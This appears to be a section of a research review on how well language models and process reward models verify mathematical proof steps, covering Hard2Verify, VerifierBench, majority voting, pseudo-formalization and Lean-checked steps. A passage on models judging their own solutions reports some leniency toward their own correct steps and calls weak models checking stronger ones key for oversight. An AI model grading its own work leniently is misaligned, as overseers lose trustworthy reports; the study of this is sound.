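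When accuracy matters more than cost, prompting a larger reasoning model is hard to beat. The 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scores 82.6 with eight runs, while QwQ-32B, the prompted model that wrote its training examples, scores 83.7 and o1-mini scores 87.9. None of these experiments trained a verifier from a model as strong as today's best, so they don't show how much training would improve such a model. The shrinking gains suggest that training would add less than it did for the small models of 2024.

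## How well do verifiers judge the steps of the strongest models?

The best general-purpose models judge the strongest models' steps fairly well, but most other verifiers judge them badly. Pandit and colleagues released the Hard2Verify benchmark in October 2025 to test verifiers on stronger solutions than those in ProcessBench. On its olympiad solutions by leading 2025 models, GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the wrong ones. It was less reliable at locating the first error, which it found in 63% of the flawed solutions, compared with 28% for the best process reward model (PRM).

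### Problems, solutions and annotators

The 80 problems come from ten competitions, including the Putnam and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Nearly half are from the IMO shortlists for 2023 and 2024. All the problems became public between July 2024 and July 2025, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. About 78% of the solutions answer open-ended problems, compared with 10% in ProcessBench, so a verifier can rarely rely on knowing the final answer alone.

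GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code. Pandit and colleagues dropped the solutions that were garbled or badly divided into steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

Fifty-two annotators did the grading, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions and could consult the web, mathematical software and language models. Three rounds of review followed the first grading, and the process took over 500 hours in total.

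The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are free of errors. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the solutions, and four of those are error-free. Changing the verdict on one of the 42 moves a verifier's true positive rate (TPR) on whole solutions by 2.4 points, so small differences in TPR between verifiers mean little.

### The rule for steps that build on an error

Hard2Verify counts every step that builds on an error as wrong, and this strict rule has a large effect on the step scores. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, about five each, and only one of the five is the first error. Suppose a verifier finds every first error and then judges each later step on its own. If all the later steps are locally valid, it finds every original mistake but catches only 158 of the 780 wrong steps, a true negative rate (TNR) of 20%.

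Prompted critics can adapt to the rule because their instructions state it. A classic PRM takes no instructions, so it applies the convention in its training data. A PRM trained on PRM800K, for example, was trained on no labels for steps that build on an error.

PRMBench creates the opposite conflict because it counts only the planted errors as wrong. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had told their models to reject every step after an error, and PRMBench's usual score would have penalised the models for doing so. The team therefore scored only the location of the first error.

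The first-error task avoids most of this difficulty because the labels after the first error don't matter. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids it similarly, by cutting every chain after its first error. The task still depends on what counts as an error. Hard2Verify's annotators marked a step wrong if it invoked a result without adequate support, and a verifier with a looser standard will tend to place the first error too late or miss it.

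### Scores on the two tasks

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted critics and six PRMs. The table shows seven of them.

| Verifier | Every step: TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | First error: TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 49.4 | 60.6 |
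| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 81.0 | 25.9 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 92.9 | 12.0 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 97.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 55.6 | 28.1 | 37.3 |

Some verifiers that did well on ProcessBench did very badly on the same task here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 and located the error in two of the 158 flawed solutions.

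Several things changed between the two benchmarks. The problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, most problems have no final answer to check, and the annotators demanded more justification. The scores don't show how much each change contributed.

The PRM scores are also less precise than the others. Pandit and colleagues chose each PRM's cut-off on 100 of the 200 solutions, and the published rates for the 72-billion-parameter model match a test on the other 100. Only 18 of those are sound, so its TPR of 55.6% is 10 solutions out of 18. The gap to GPT-5 is still far too wide to be due to chance, since the PRM located 23 of 82 errors and GPT-5 located 99 of 158.

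The strict rule hardly affects the first-error task, so it can't explain that gap either. But it may well explain part of the PRM's 22.1% TNR on single steps, which is close to the 20% in the worked example above.

### How weak verifiers fail

Weak prompted critics accept too many wrong steps. Across all 23 critics, the true positive rate on single steps (the share of correct steps accepted) only varies between 84% and 98%, while the true negative rate (the share of wrong steps rejected) varies between 10% and 79%. Good critics therefore differ from bad ones almost entirely in their ability to catch wrong steps. GPT-4.1, for example, accepts 98% of the correct steps but also 86% of the wrong ones.

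Pandit and colleagues examined errors that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranking critic, missed in solutions to IMO-level problems. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that an equality holds for a single input and then treats it as an identity between polynomials. The critic accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a number as an integer plus a remainder and considers only the case where the integer is odd. The annotators flagged the missing even case, but the critic found no error.

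In both examples, the error is something the solution leaves out. A critic that checks a solution line by line may judge each sentence plausible and so miss the omission. Verifiers on PRMBench similarly did poorly when a necessary condition was missing.

On whole solutions, the PRMs often flag the wrong steps rather than accept too much. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flags something in 78% of the flawed solutions, but its first flag is on the right step in only 28%, and it rejects nearly half of the sound ones. Skywork-PRM-7B rejects more than 80% of the sound solutions but locates only about 5% of the errors.

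### Asking for the first error, or working it out from step labels

Pandit and colleagues asked all 23 critics to identify the first wrong step, and also inferred it from each critic's step labels. Inferring it from the labels gave a higher balanced F1 for 12 critics and a lower one for 11.

The published results for this comparison are balanced accuracy and balanced F1, from which the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) can be calculated. With step labels, a critic accepts a solution only if it marks every step as correct, so its TPR is the same as on the whole-solution task. The TNR can then be calculated from the TPR and balanced accuracy.

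| Critic | Asked directly: TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | From step labels: TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 81.0 | 51.3 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.4 | 39.9 | 45.3 | 90.5 | 42.4 | 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1 | 30.4 | 45.2 | 97.6 | 20.3 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 12.0 | 21.3 | 97.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |

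Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling each step makes a model inspect the solution more closely, which helps if the model is capable enough. This explanation fits GPT-5, which locates eight more errors when it labels each step, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which locates two fewer. Gemini's ten-point gain comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms, as it accepts 34 of the 42 sound solutions instead of 22.

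All five critics accept more sound solutions when they label every step than when they are asked for the first incorrect step, perhaps because that request leads a model to name one even when none exists. Without the request, the strong critics stop reporting errors that don't exist, and the weak ones, which already accepted too many solutions, accept even more.

The step labels also show that GPT-5 detects errors more often than it locates them. It objects to at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but its first objection matches the annotators' label in only 107. In the other 41, it rejects a bad solution but points to the wrong step. That is acceptable for filtering out bad solutions, but not for repairing them.

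### Longer thinking or more votes

Pandit and colleagues tried two ways of using more computation to label every step: one long check or many short ones. The gpt-oss models and GPT-5 have three settings for how long they reason. Moving from low to high raised balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 improved by about 12% of its low-effort score.

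For the short checks, they ran gpt-oss-20b 32 times on each solution at the low setting. They drew between 4 and 16 of these runs at random, took a majority vote on each step, and repeated the draw ten times. The votes scored barely better than a single run. Their explanation is that checking a proof is sequential work that needs thought at each step, so several rushed judgments can't replace a careful one.

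A simpler explanation may be enough, namely that majority voting corrects mistakes a critic makes occasionally but makes those it commits in most runs more frequent. If a critic catches a certain wrong step in 40% of independent runs, a majority of 15 runs catches it only about 21% of the time.

The first-error results in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* fit this account. On Hard2Verify, taking the most common answer from eight runs of Qwen3-8B reduced false alarms, raising TPR from 78.6% to 92.1%, but it caught few additional errors, with TNR rising only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Voting also raised the TPR of FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20b trained as a verifier, by 11 points, while its TNR stayed at about 28%.

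In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) counted a step as wrong if any of eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify but produced more false alarms.

### Models judging their own solutions

Three of the critics had also written the solutions, so Pandit and colleagues could check whether models are lenient with their own work. The results show some sign of this for correct steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepts its own correct steps more often than other models', but by smaller margins.

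A verifier should accept correct steps, so this leniency is a problem only if it extends to wrong ones. Gemini catches a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's, but GPT-5 also catches its smallest share in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's mistakes seem to be hard for all verifiers to spot, and this comparison doesn't show how much of Gemini's difficulty with them comes from judging its own work.

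All three critics found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 caught few errors in the solutions of the two stronger models. A weaker model checking a stronger one is the case that matters most for oversight.

### Is verifying easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues also compared how well each model verifies steps with how well it solves problems. For every solution, they calculated the share of steps that the model wrote correctly and the share that it then labelled correctly. On nearly all problems, all three models labelled a larger share correctly than they wrote correctly. This makes Pandit and colleagues somewhat optimistic that a verifier might not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

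Comparing a model's accuracy at labelling steps with its accuracy at writing them is much less informative than it looks, because labelling is easier. Guessing at random between "correct" and "incorrect" labels half of all steps correctly on average, while random guessing has almost no chance of producing even part of an olympiad proof.

The problem shows up clearly in the arithmetic. If a share s of the steps in a solution is correct, then:

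- Share of steps labelled correctly = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR

This share equals s for a verifier that marks every step as correct, so a verifier can tie with the solver on every solution without checking anything. To beat the solver, it only has to flag a few more wrong steps than correct ones.

This test is easy to pass, since GPT-4.1 would pass it while missing 86% of the wrong steps. GPT-4.1 wrote none of the solutions, but if its rates on correct and wrong steps are applied to the whole set, it labels 63% of all steps correctly. Only 58% of the steps are themselves correct, so by this test it would be better at verifying than the writers were at solving.

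The strict rule also helps the verifier. Once the verifier has noticed the first error, it can label most of the remaining steps by marking every step that depends on that error as wrong. The rule doesn't help the solver, whose early error makes all those steps count as wrong.

A better measure would be how often a model locates the first error in its own flawed solutions, because each success would mean finding in review an error it had missed while writing. Pandit and colleagues don't report this figure separately. GPT-5's 68% with step labels covers solutions written by all three models, and Claude Sonnet 4's easy errors probably raise it.

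Other evidence suggests that solving and verifying are related but separate skills. Pandit and colleagues observe that their ranking of critics roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a verifier needs some mathematical ability. But practice at solving doesn't seem to be enough. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to solve problems, its accuracy on validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score at labelling proof steps in their own test set barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%.

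The Hard2Verify comparison doesn't establish that verifying is easier than solving, though that may still be true. Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble with stronger models' errors, which is a reason to doubt that weak verifiers will be good enough.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

Two groups ran newer models on Hard2Verify in 2026. In August, *Reasoning Jury*, by Wang and colleagues, reported balanced F1 for labelling every step. In October, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported balanced accuracy for judging whole solutions, a metric on which accepting every solution scores 50. The table lists their results beside the original ones.

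| Verifier | Results published | Every step, balanced F1 | Whole solution, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | October 2025 | 74.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | October 2025 | 60.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.4, original prompt | August 2026 | 85.3 | – |
| GPT-5.4, new prompt | August 2026 | 83.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new prompt | August 2026 | 73.7 | – |
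| Gemini 3.1 Pro, new prompt | August 2026 | 69.5 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, new prompt | August 2026 | 65.4 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | – | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | – | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2026 | – | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | – | 81.0 |

No 2026 model scores above GPT-5 on either measure, which is surprising given how much these models have improved at mathematics. Part of the reason is sampling error, which is about six points either way for GPT-5's 89.7, so the four newest models may well be as good or slightly better. The annotators' strict standard of justification may also limit scores in a way that better mathematical ability wouldn't necessarily overcome.

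Differences between prompts also affect the scores. The new prompt is probably why Gemini 3.1 Pro scores much lower than its predecessor. It asks for a list of defects and tells the model to discard any complaint that isn't specific enough, and any step not on the list counts as correct. gpt-oss-120b scores nine points lower with this prompt than Pandit and colleagues had reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro catches only 56.5% of the wrong steps, perhaps because it omits its less certain objections. GPT-5.4, the only model that Wang and colleagues tested with both prompts, scores only slightly lower with the new one.

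The ranking therefore changes less than it appears to in the table. OpenAI's models still lead at labelling steps, by about ten points when all models get the same prompt. They no longer lead at judging whole solutions, where Claude Fable 5.1 is half a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Trained verifiers have improved but still score below commercial models. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write proofs in which each sentence came with a line of formal code. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, then tested each line, and the result became the label for its sentence. Qwen3-4B scored 72.8 on whole solutions after training on these labels, compared with 63.1 after equally long training on PRM800K. A longer run with additional data reached 79.0, still below all four commercial models.

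The benefit of training over prompting alone is hard to judge. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 37.1, below the baseline of 50, probably because many of its answers were unreadable and counted as wrong. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 52.4 in the same study, but 77.6 when Pandit and colleagues prompted it. That higher score exceeds the trained 4-billion-parameter verifier's score in the main comparison.

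The first-error results for FARE-20B raise a similar doubt. Training raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 31.4 to 41.5, but the untrained model was run at its low reasoning setting. Pandit and colleagues got 45.3 from the untrained model at its high setting, though with a different prompt.

None of these 2026 studies reports how well the newest frontier models locate the first error on Hard2Verify, the task with the most room for improvement. The closest result is in *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on proofs for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. The model correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly judged that there was none, in 72.3% of the proofs. A system that also checked selected steps in Lean raised this to 81.4%. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 is exactly right on 66% of the solutions when asked directly and on 71.5% with step labels,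 so the two models look similar, although they were tested on different proofs.

The solutions in Hard2Verify are more than a year old. If stronger models continue to make errors that are harder to catch, verifiers will score lower on proofs by the leading models of late 2026 than they do on Hard2Verify.

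## Can general models check proofs in advanced and research mathematics?

The best general models tested by July 2026 check advanced proofs moderately well, but not well enough to replace a mathematician. They agreed with experts' verdicts on about three-quarters of undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs, but the reasons they gave were often incomplete or wrong. In research mathematics, models missed roughly a third to a half of the known errors, though this evidence comes from much smaller test sets.

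### Undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs

Most of the evidence at this level comes from VerifierBench, the proof-checking half of AdvancedMathBench. Kong and colleagues took problems from textbooks, university exams, doctoral qualifying exams and a contest for college students. Language models wrote the benchmark's 888 proofs, and experts with doctoral-level training labelled them.

Kong and colleagues chose proofs that are hard to judge. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, check every candidate several times, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The error rates below are therefore probably higher than they would be on an unselected sample. The experts could also see reviews written by models. They were told not to trust them, but the reviews may still have influenced some labels.

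The table gives averages over four runs. In the last two columns, the model's reasons count as well as its verdict. GPT-5.5-xhigh is GPT-5.5 at its longest reasoning setting.

| Model | TPR, verdict | TNR, verdict | Balanced F1, verdict | TNR, with reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
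| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly every valid proof but also 62% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh catches almost twice as many flawed proofs but rejects about a fifth of the valid ones. A longer reasoning setting doesn't seem to improve the verdict, since GPT-5.5 has a balanced F1 of 76.0 at both "high" and "xhigh". Stronger models have come out since this test.

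Some of the over-acceptance may come from counting proofs with only recoverable errors as flawed. Kong and colleagues don't report separate rates for these proofs.

### When the reasons also have to be right

To score the reasons, Kong and colleagues had another model, gpt-oss-120b, compare each review with the experts' notes. This is much easier than checking the proof, because the notes already identify the errors. The model's grades agreed with human grades 96.7% of the time.

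The scale has four grades. Take the proof about circles and perimeters described earlier, which has a recoverable error at step 5 and a fatal one at step 9:

- A review that correctly explains both errors, with no serious false objections, scores 1.
- A review that explains the fatal error but misses the slip scores 0.75.
- A review that rejects the proof but misses the fatal error scores 0.5.
- A review that accepts the proof scores 0.

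The best score of 65.1 is not a success rate, because a model gets half credit when it rejects a flawed proof for entirely the wrong reason and loses a quarter of the credit when it overlooks a trivial slip.

The published figures still limit how often the reasons could have been wrong. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejects 73.3% of the flawed proofs and scores 55.1 on them, so a correct rejection earns about 0.75 on average. At most half of those rejections can then have the lowest passing grade, so the model rejected between 37% and 73% of the flawed proofs for substantially the right reason.

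Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 0.92 per correct rejection, the highest of any model tested. It rejects proofs much less often than GPT-5.5, but when it rejects a flawed proof, its explanation usually matches the experts'. Perhaps it catches only the more obvious errors, which are also easier to explain.

### Why strong provers reject valid proofs

Kong and colleagues classified GPT-5.5-xhigh's mistakes and found that it had rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It rejected proofs for conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation. In their example, a verifier rejects a valid stability argument because the proof uses a standard linear approximation without deriving it.

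The same model accepted 112 flawed proofs. In 51 of these the error was an unjustified leap, and in 14 it was an incomplete argument, such as a missing case. So GPT-5.5-xhigh flags gaps that experts accept but also misses gaps that they count as errors, which means its standard differs from theirs rather than simply being too high.

In another 11 of the 112, the proof cites the wrong earlier step but the mathematics is right. Few mathematicians would reject a proof for that, so the count somewhat overstates how many bad proofs got through.

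The test itself may encourage strictness. The prompt instructs the model to judge under-justified steps conservatively, and the scoring treats any substantive item in the model's list of errors as a rejection. A response that calls a proof sound but lists a step as needing one more line of explanation can easily be counted as a rejection.

A model's ability to write proofs is also part of the explanation. Kong and colleagues compared proof writing with proof checking on 31 doctoral-level problems, with 91 proofs to check. They ranked eleven models (counting GPT-5.5's two settings separately) by how well they wrote proofs. That ranking was close to the ranking by TNR, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlations with TPR (−0.49) and balanced F1 (0.21) were weaker, and with only eleven models, either could be due to chance.

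Strong provers aren't always strict verifiers, although a model that can write a complete proof presumably notices a missing step, even one a reader wouldn't need. Claude Opus 4.8, among the best at writing these proofs, accepted 96% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover, accepted only 53%. GLM-5.2, a middling prover, had the highest balanced F1, at 68.1.

Competition mathematics provides similar evidence. Luong and colleagues, cited by Barkallah and colleagues, found that Gemini Deep Think, which won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

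### A verifier trained on expert judgments

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, starting from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. They collected about 2,000 expert-labelled proofs and used reinforcement learning with the four-grade scale as the reward, so the model received a higher reward for finding the right error than for rejecting the proof without finding it.

Most of the labelled proofs were flawed, so the model learned to reject proofs too often. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. They then added to the training data about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models such as GPT-5.5 had accepted. In the final system, the verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable.

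The next table gives verdict scores on 94 held-out proofs. Each trained version adds something to the one above it, except for the two alternative rewards.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained, reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained, reward for the reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert labels | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
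| With repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With eight passes | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, prompted | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

In the main comparison, the trained verifier scored 82.1 with eight passes and GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 70.6, but Kong and colleagues don't say whether GPT-5.5-xhigh also got eight passes. Elsewhere in the study, they scored each run separately and averaged the results. Without the eight passes, the trained verifier still leads by 79.1 to 70.6, a good result for a 35-billion-parameter model.

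However, the lead rests on very few proofs. The final rates fit a test set of 34 valid and 60 flawed proofs. If that is the size, the trained verifier accepted about 28 of the valid proofs in a single pass, and GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 21 or 22. GPT-5.5-xhigh caught 48 of the flawed proofs, and the trained verifier caught 46. Before the extra passes, the trained verifier's only advantage was therefore that it accepted about six more valid proofs.

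One would expect this if the training mainly taught the model which omissions these experts forgive. The training and test labels follow the same annotation protocol, so the verifier was tested on the standard it had learned. That suits its main job, which is to grade new proofs for the same benchmark. The test results are weaker evidence that it would beat GPT-5.5-xhigh on proofs labelled by other mathematicians with different habits.

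The comparison may favour the trained verifier in two other ways. Kong and colleagues describe the result as generalisation to unseen proofs, not unseen problems, and the training data may include other proofs of the same theorems. Their grading pipeline also uses a reference solution, and they don't say whether the general models had one in this comparison. All three general models were stricter here than on the full benchmark, which might mean they had a reference solution or might reflect the sample.

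### Proofs in a minimal formal language

Models check proofs much better when the rules leave little to interpret. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses propositional logic proofs written in a small language that the prompt describes in full. Each inference specifies the rule used and the formulas it is applied to. A program checks the proofs, so the labels don't depend on anyone's idea of adequate justification.

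Their main checking task has 300 proofs, half of them flawed, averaging 31 lines. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on 97%, and was right on 94% when it also had to report the first error and its type. On VerifierBench, the same model catches only 49% of the flawed proofs. The two sets differ in much more than notation, but the contrast suggests that models don't struggle with advanced proofs because they can't follow explicit rules.

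Even explicit rules don't make the models fully consistent. One rule infers q from "p or q" and the opposite of p. The prompt defines A and not-A as opposites of each other. GPT-5.2 rejected one correct use of the rule on the grounds that not-B is not the opposite of not-not-B, but in another proof it accepted C as the opposite of not-C, which is the same pattern. GPT-5 objected to a skipped double negation in several proofs but accepted the same shortcut in another.

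Length is a more serious problem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also built 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, planted one error in each of nine, and gave them all to four leading models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the right verdict on 69%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52%. Accepting every proof would have scored 82%. Gemini must have rejected at least 15 of the 41 valid proofs. False alarms seem to accumulate as proofs get longer, as they did for GPT-4 in 2023.

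### Splitting a proof into self-contained pieces

If long and loosely written proofs are hard to check, one remedy is to rewrite them first. Barkallah and colleagues call their version pseudo-formalization. It keeps the proof in ordinary language but gives it the structure of a formal one, in four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each has its own premises, conclusion and argument, and names the other modules it relies on. The model can then compare the rewritten version with the original and correct differences.
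2. The same model checks one module at a time. It sees the premises and the statements of any results the module uses, which it assumes to be true, but not the rest of the proof.
3. A further call to the model collects the objections, discards those below a chosen level of seriousness, and traces the rest back to the original text.
4. The whole process runs several times, and an error counts if any run reports it.

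They illustrate this with a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early result establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as though all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign, which doesn't follow. For example, the set {1, −2} contains no number together with its negative, but its elements have different signs. The two statements are easy to confuse in a long solution. The checker of the later lemma catches the mismatch because it is given the exact wording of the earlier result and little else.

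Barkallah and colleagues prove that if a proof is suitably divided, the amount of text needed for each check doesn't grow with the proof's length. Measurements on Hard2Verify were consistent with this. The method, with eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on that benchmark, caught about as many wrong steps as direct judging and raised 28% fewer false flags per proof.

Some of the benefit comes from the rewriting alone, because having a model read the rewritten proof in one go also outperformed direct judging. Rewriting also adds a risk, because the checker will never see an error that the model repairs while restating the proof.

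### Checking selected steps in Lean

*FaithSieve*, by Wang and colleagues, goes further and translates some of the steps into Lean, a formal proof checker. Lean never wrongly accepts a proof of the statement it receives, but that statement may differ from the one in the original proof. Suppose a proof claims that n is even because n² is even. If the translation adds "n is even" to the assumptions, Lean will accept it whether or not the original step is valid. A prover might also get from a true starting point to a true conclusion without using a false step in between.

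FaithSieve deals with both problems by working on small pieces and testing each translation:

1. A language model divides the proof into small transitions and records, for each one, what has been assumed and what remains to be proved. An olympiad proof has about 16 of these on average.
2. A quick scan gives each transition a suspicion score. The system takes the earliest suspicious one, together with up to six before it, for closer inspection.
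3. The model restates each selected transition as an explicit claim, such as "under these assumptions, this equation follows".
4. A simple calculator checks purely numerical claims. The model translates the others into Lean, and the system tests whether each translation is faithful.
5. If it is, a prover spends up to ten minutes trying to prove the claim, or to refute it if the step looks wrong. Running out of time counts as no evidence either way.
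6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model weighs everything it has and decides.

The faithfulness test combines three scores between 0 and 1, all from a language model:

- Faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

With invented scores of 1 for the premises, 0.49 for the conclusion and 0.8 overall, the result is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A low overall score, for example because the implication runs the wrong way, lowers the result even if the individual parts match well.

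Wang and colleagues tested general models as proof checkers on the olympiad proofs mentioned earlier and on 200 university-level proofs in topology, algebra, analysis and optimisation. The rates below are for the first-error task and are calculated from their accuracies and error counts.

| Proofs | Method, using GPT-5.4 | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Direct judging | 78.4 | 67.5 | 72.6 |
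| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 90.8 | 74.1 | 81.6 |
| University | Direct judging | 83.1 | 60.0 | 69.7 |
| University | FaithSieve | 93.1 | 68.6 | 79.0 |

FaithSieve raises fewer false alarms than direct judging and locates errors more accurately, but it doesn't detect more flawed proofs. On the olympiad set, both methods accepted 8 of the 197 flawed proofs. On the university set, FaithSieve accepted 6 of 70 and direct judging accepted 4. Lean may be most useful for confirming valid steps that look suspicious, since a successful proof of a faithful translation shows that the step is valid.

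When Wang and colleagues loosened or removed the faithfulness test, exact accuracy on the olympiad set fell by more than ten points to 70.9%, slightly below direct judging. But the test is lenient. Human experts judged 20 of 135 translations unfaithful, and 13 of those had passed the test. About one in nine of the translations that passed therefore expressed something other than the original claim.

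FaithSieve also used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as direct judging. The direct judge averaged about 900 tokens, including the problem and the proof, so it apparently did little reasoning before it answered. Wang and colleagues also tested five votes and, separately, two critics with an adjudicator. Each reached 76.0% exact accuracy on the university set, compared with 84.5% for FaithSieve. It would be useful to compare FaithSieve with a single GPT-5.4 critic allowed to reason for much longer.

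GPT-4o wrote all of these proofs, and its errors are probably easier to detect than those of current models. When judging directly, GPT-5.4 missed 4% of the flawed olympiad proofs outright, whereas GPT-5.5-xhigh missed 27% on VerifierBench.

On the university set, where 130 of the 200 proofs are valid, accepting every proof gives an exact accuracy of 65%. Two small verifiers scored below this baseline. A prompted Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.0%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, used without further training, scored 47.5%.

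### Research mathematics

Research proofs are longer and often depend on results that the reader has to know or look up. Barkallah and colleagues built two test sets from them. The first, ArxivMathGradingBench, contains 109 known errors from 100 mathematics papers whose authors later posted a correction naming the faulty result. Some of the errors are minor, but others are more serious. For example, one author reported that the proof of a lemma was wrong and that the main result might no longer hold.

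GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs, with or without pseudo-formalization. At every number of runs, pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors than direct judging and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. Both approaches still produced several such objections per paper. Some of these may be genuine, because authors don't necessarily find or announce every mistake, so the set can't give a true false-alarm rate.

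The second set, FirstProofGradingBench, has more detailed labels but only 16 proofs. They come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose questions from their own research and referee the answers of AI systems. Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs, with 24 errors in total, and 3 sound ones.

In one run, GPT-5.5, with web search and a high reasoning setting, found 54% of the errors (about 13) when it judged the proofs directly and 66% (about 16) with pseudo-formalization. In both cases, roughly a quarter of its objections matched nothing in the referees' reports. Extra runs raised the pseudo-formal result to 71% and barely changed the direct result.

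A difference of three errors is too small to show which method is better. GPT-5.5 also merged the referees' reports into the list of errors and judged which objections matched that list, so any blind spot it has could affect the scoring as well as the checking. Three sound proofs are far too few to estimate how often it would wrongly reject a proof.

A study of the project's first round shows some of the errors a verifier has to catch. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those First Proof tested. They judged that all eight relied on an important claim that the proof neither justified nor sourced. One proof stated, as "a fundamental result", that two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent. The claim is false in three dimensions, but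 the later steps follow correctly from it.

They also built a tool to find such claims. It searches for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument", then uses a small language model to judge whether the sentence needed support. All five claims that the tool confirmed were real problems, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four proofs contained none of the phrases. One of them applied a genuine theorem to a case that the theorem doesn't cover, an error that a verifier can notice only if it has learned the theorem's conditions or looks them up.

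## Does error location carry over to long traces, science, code and agent runs?

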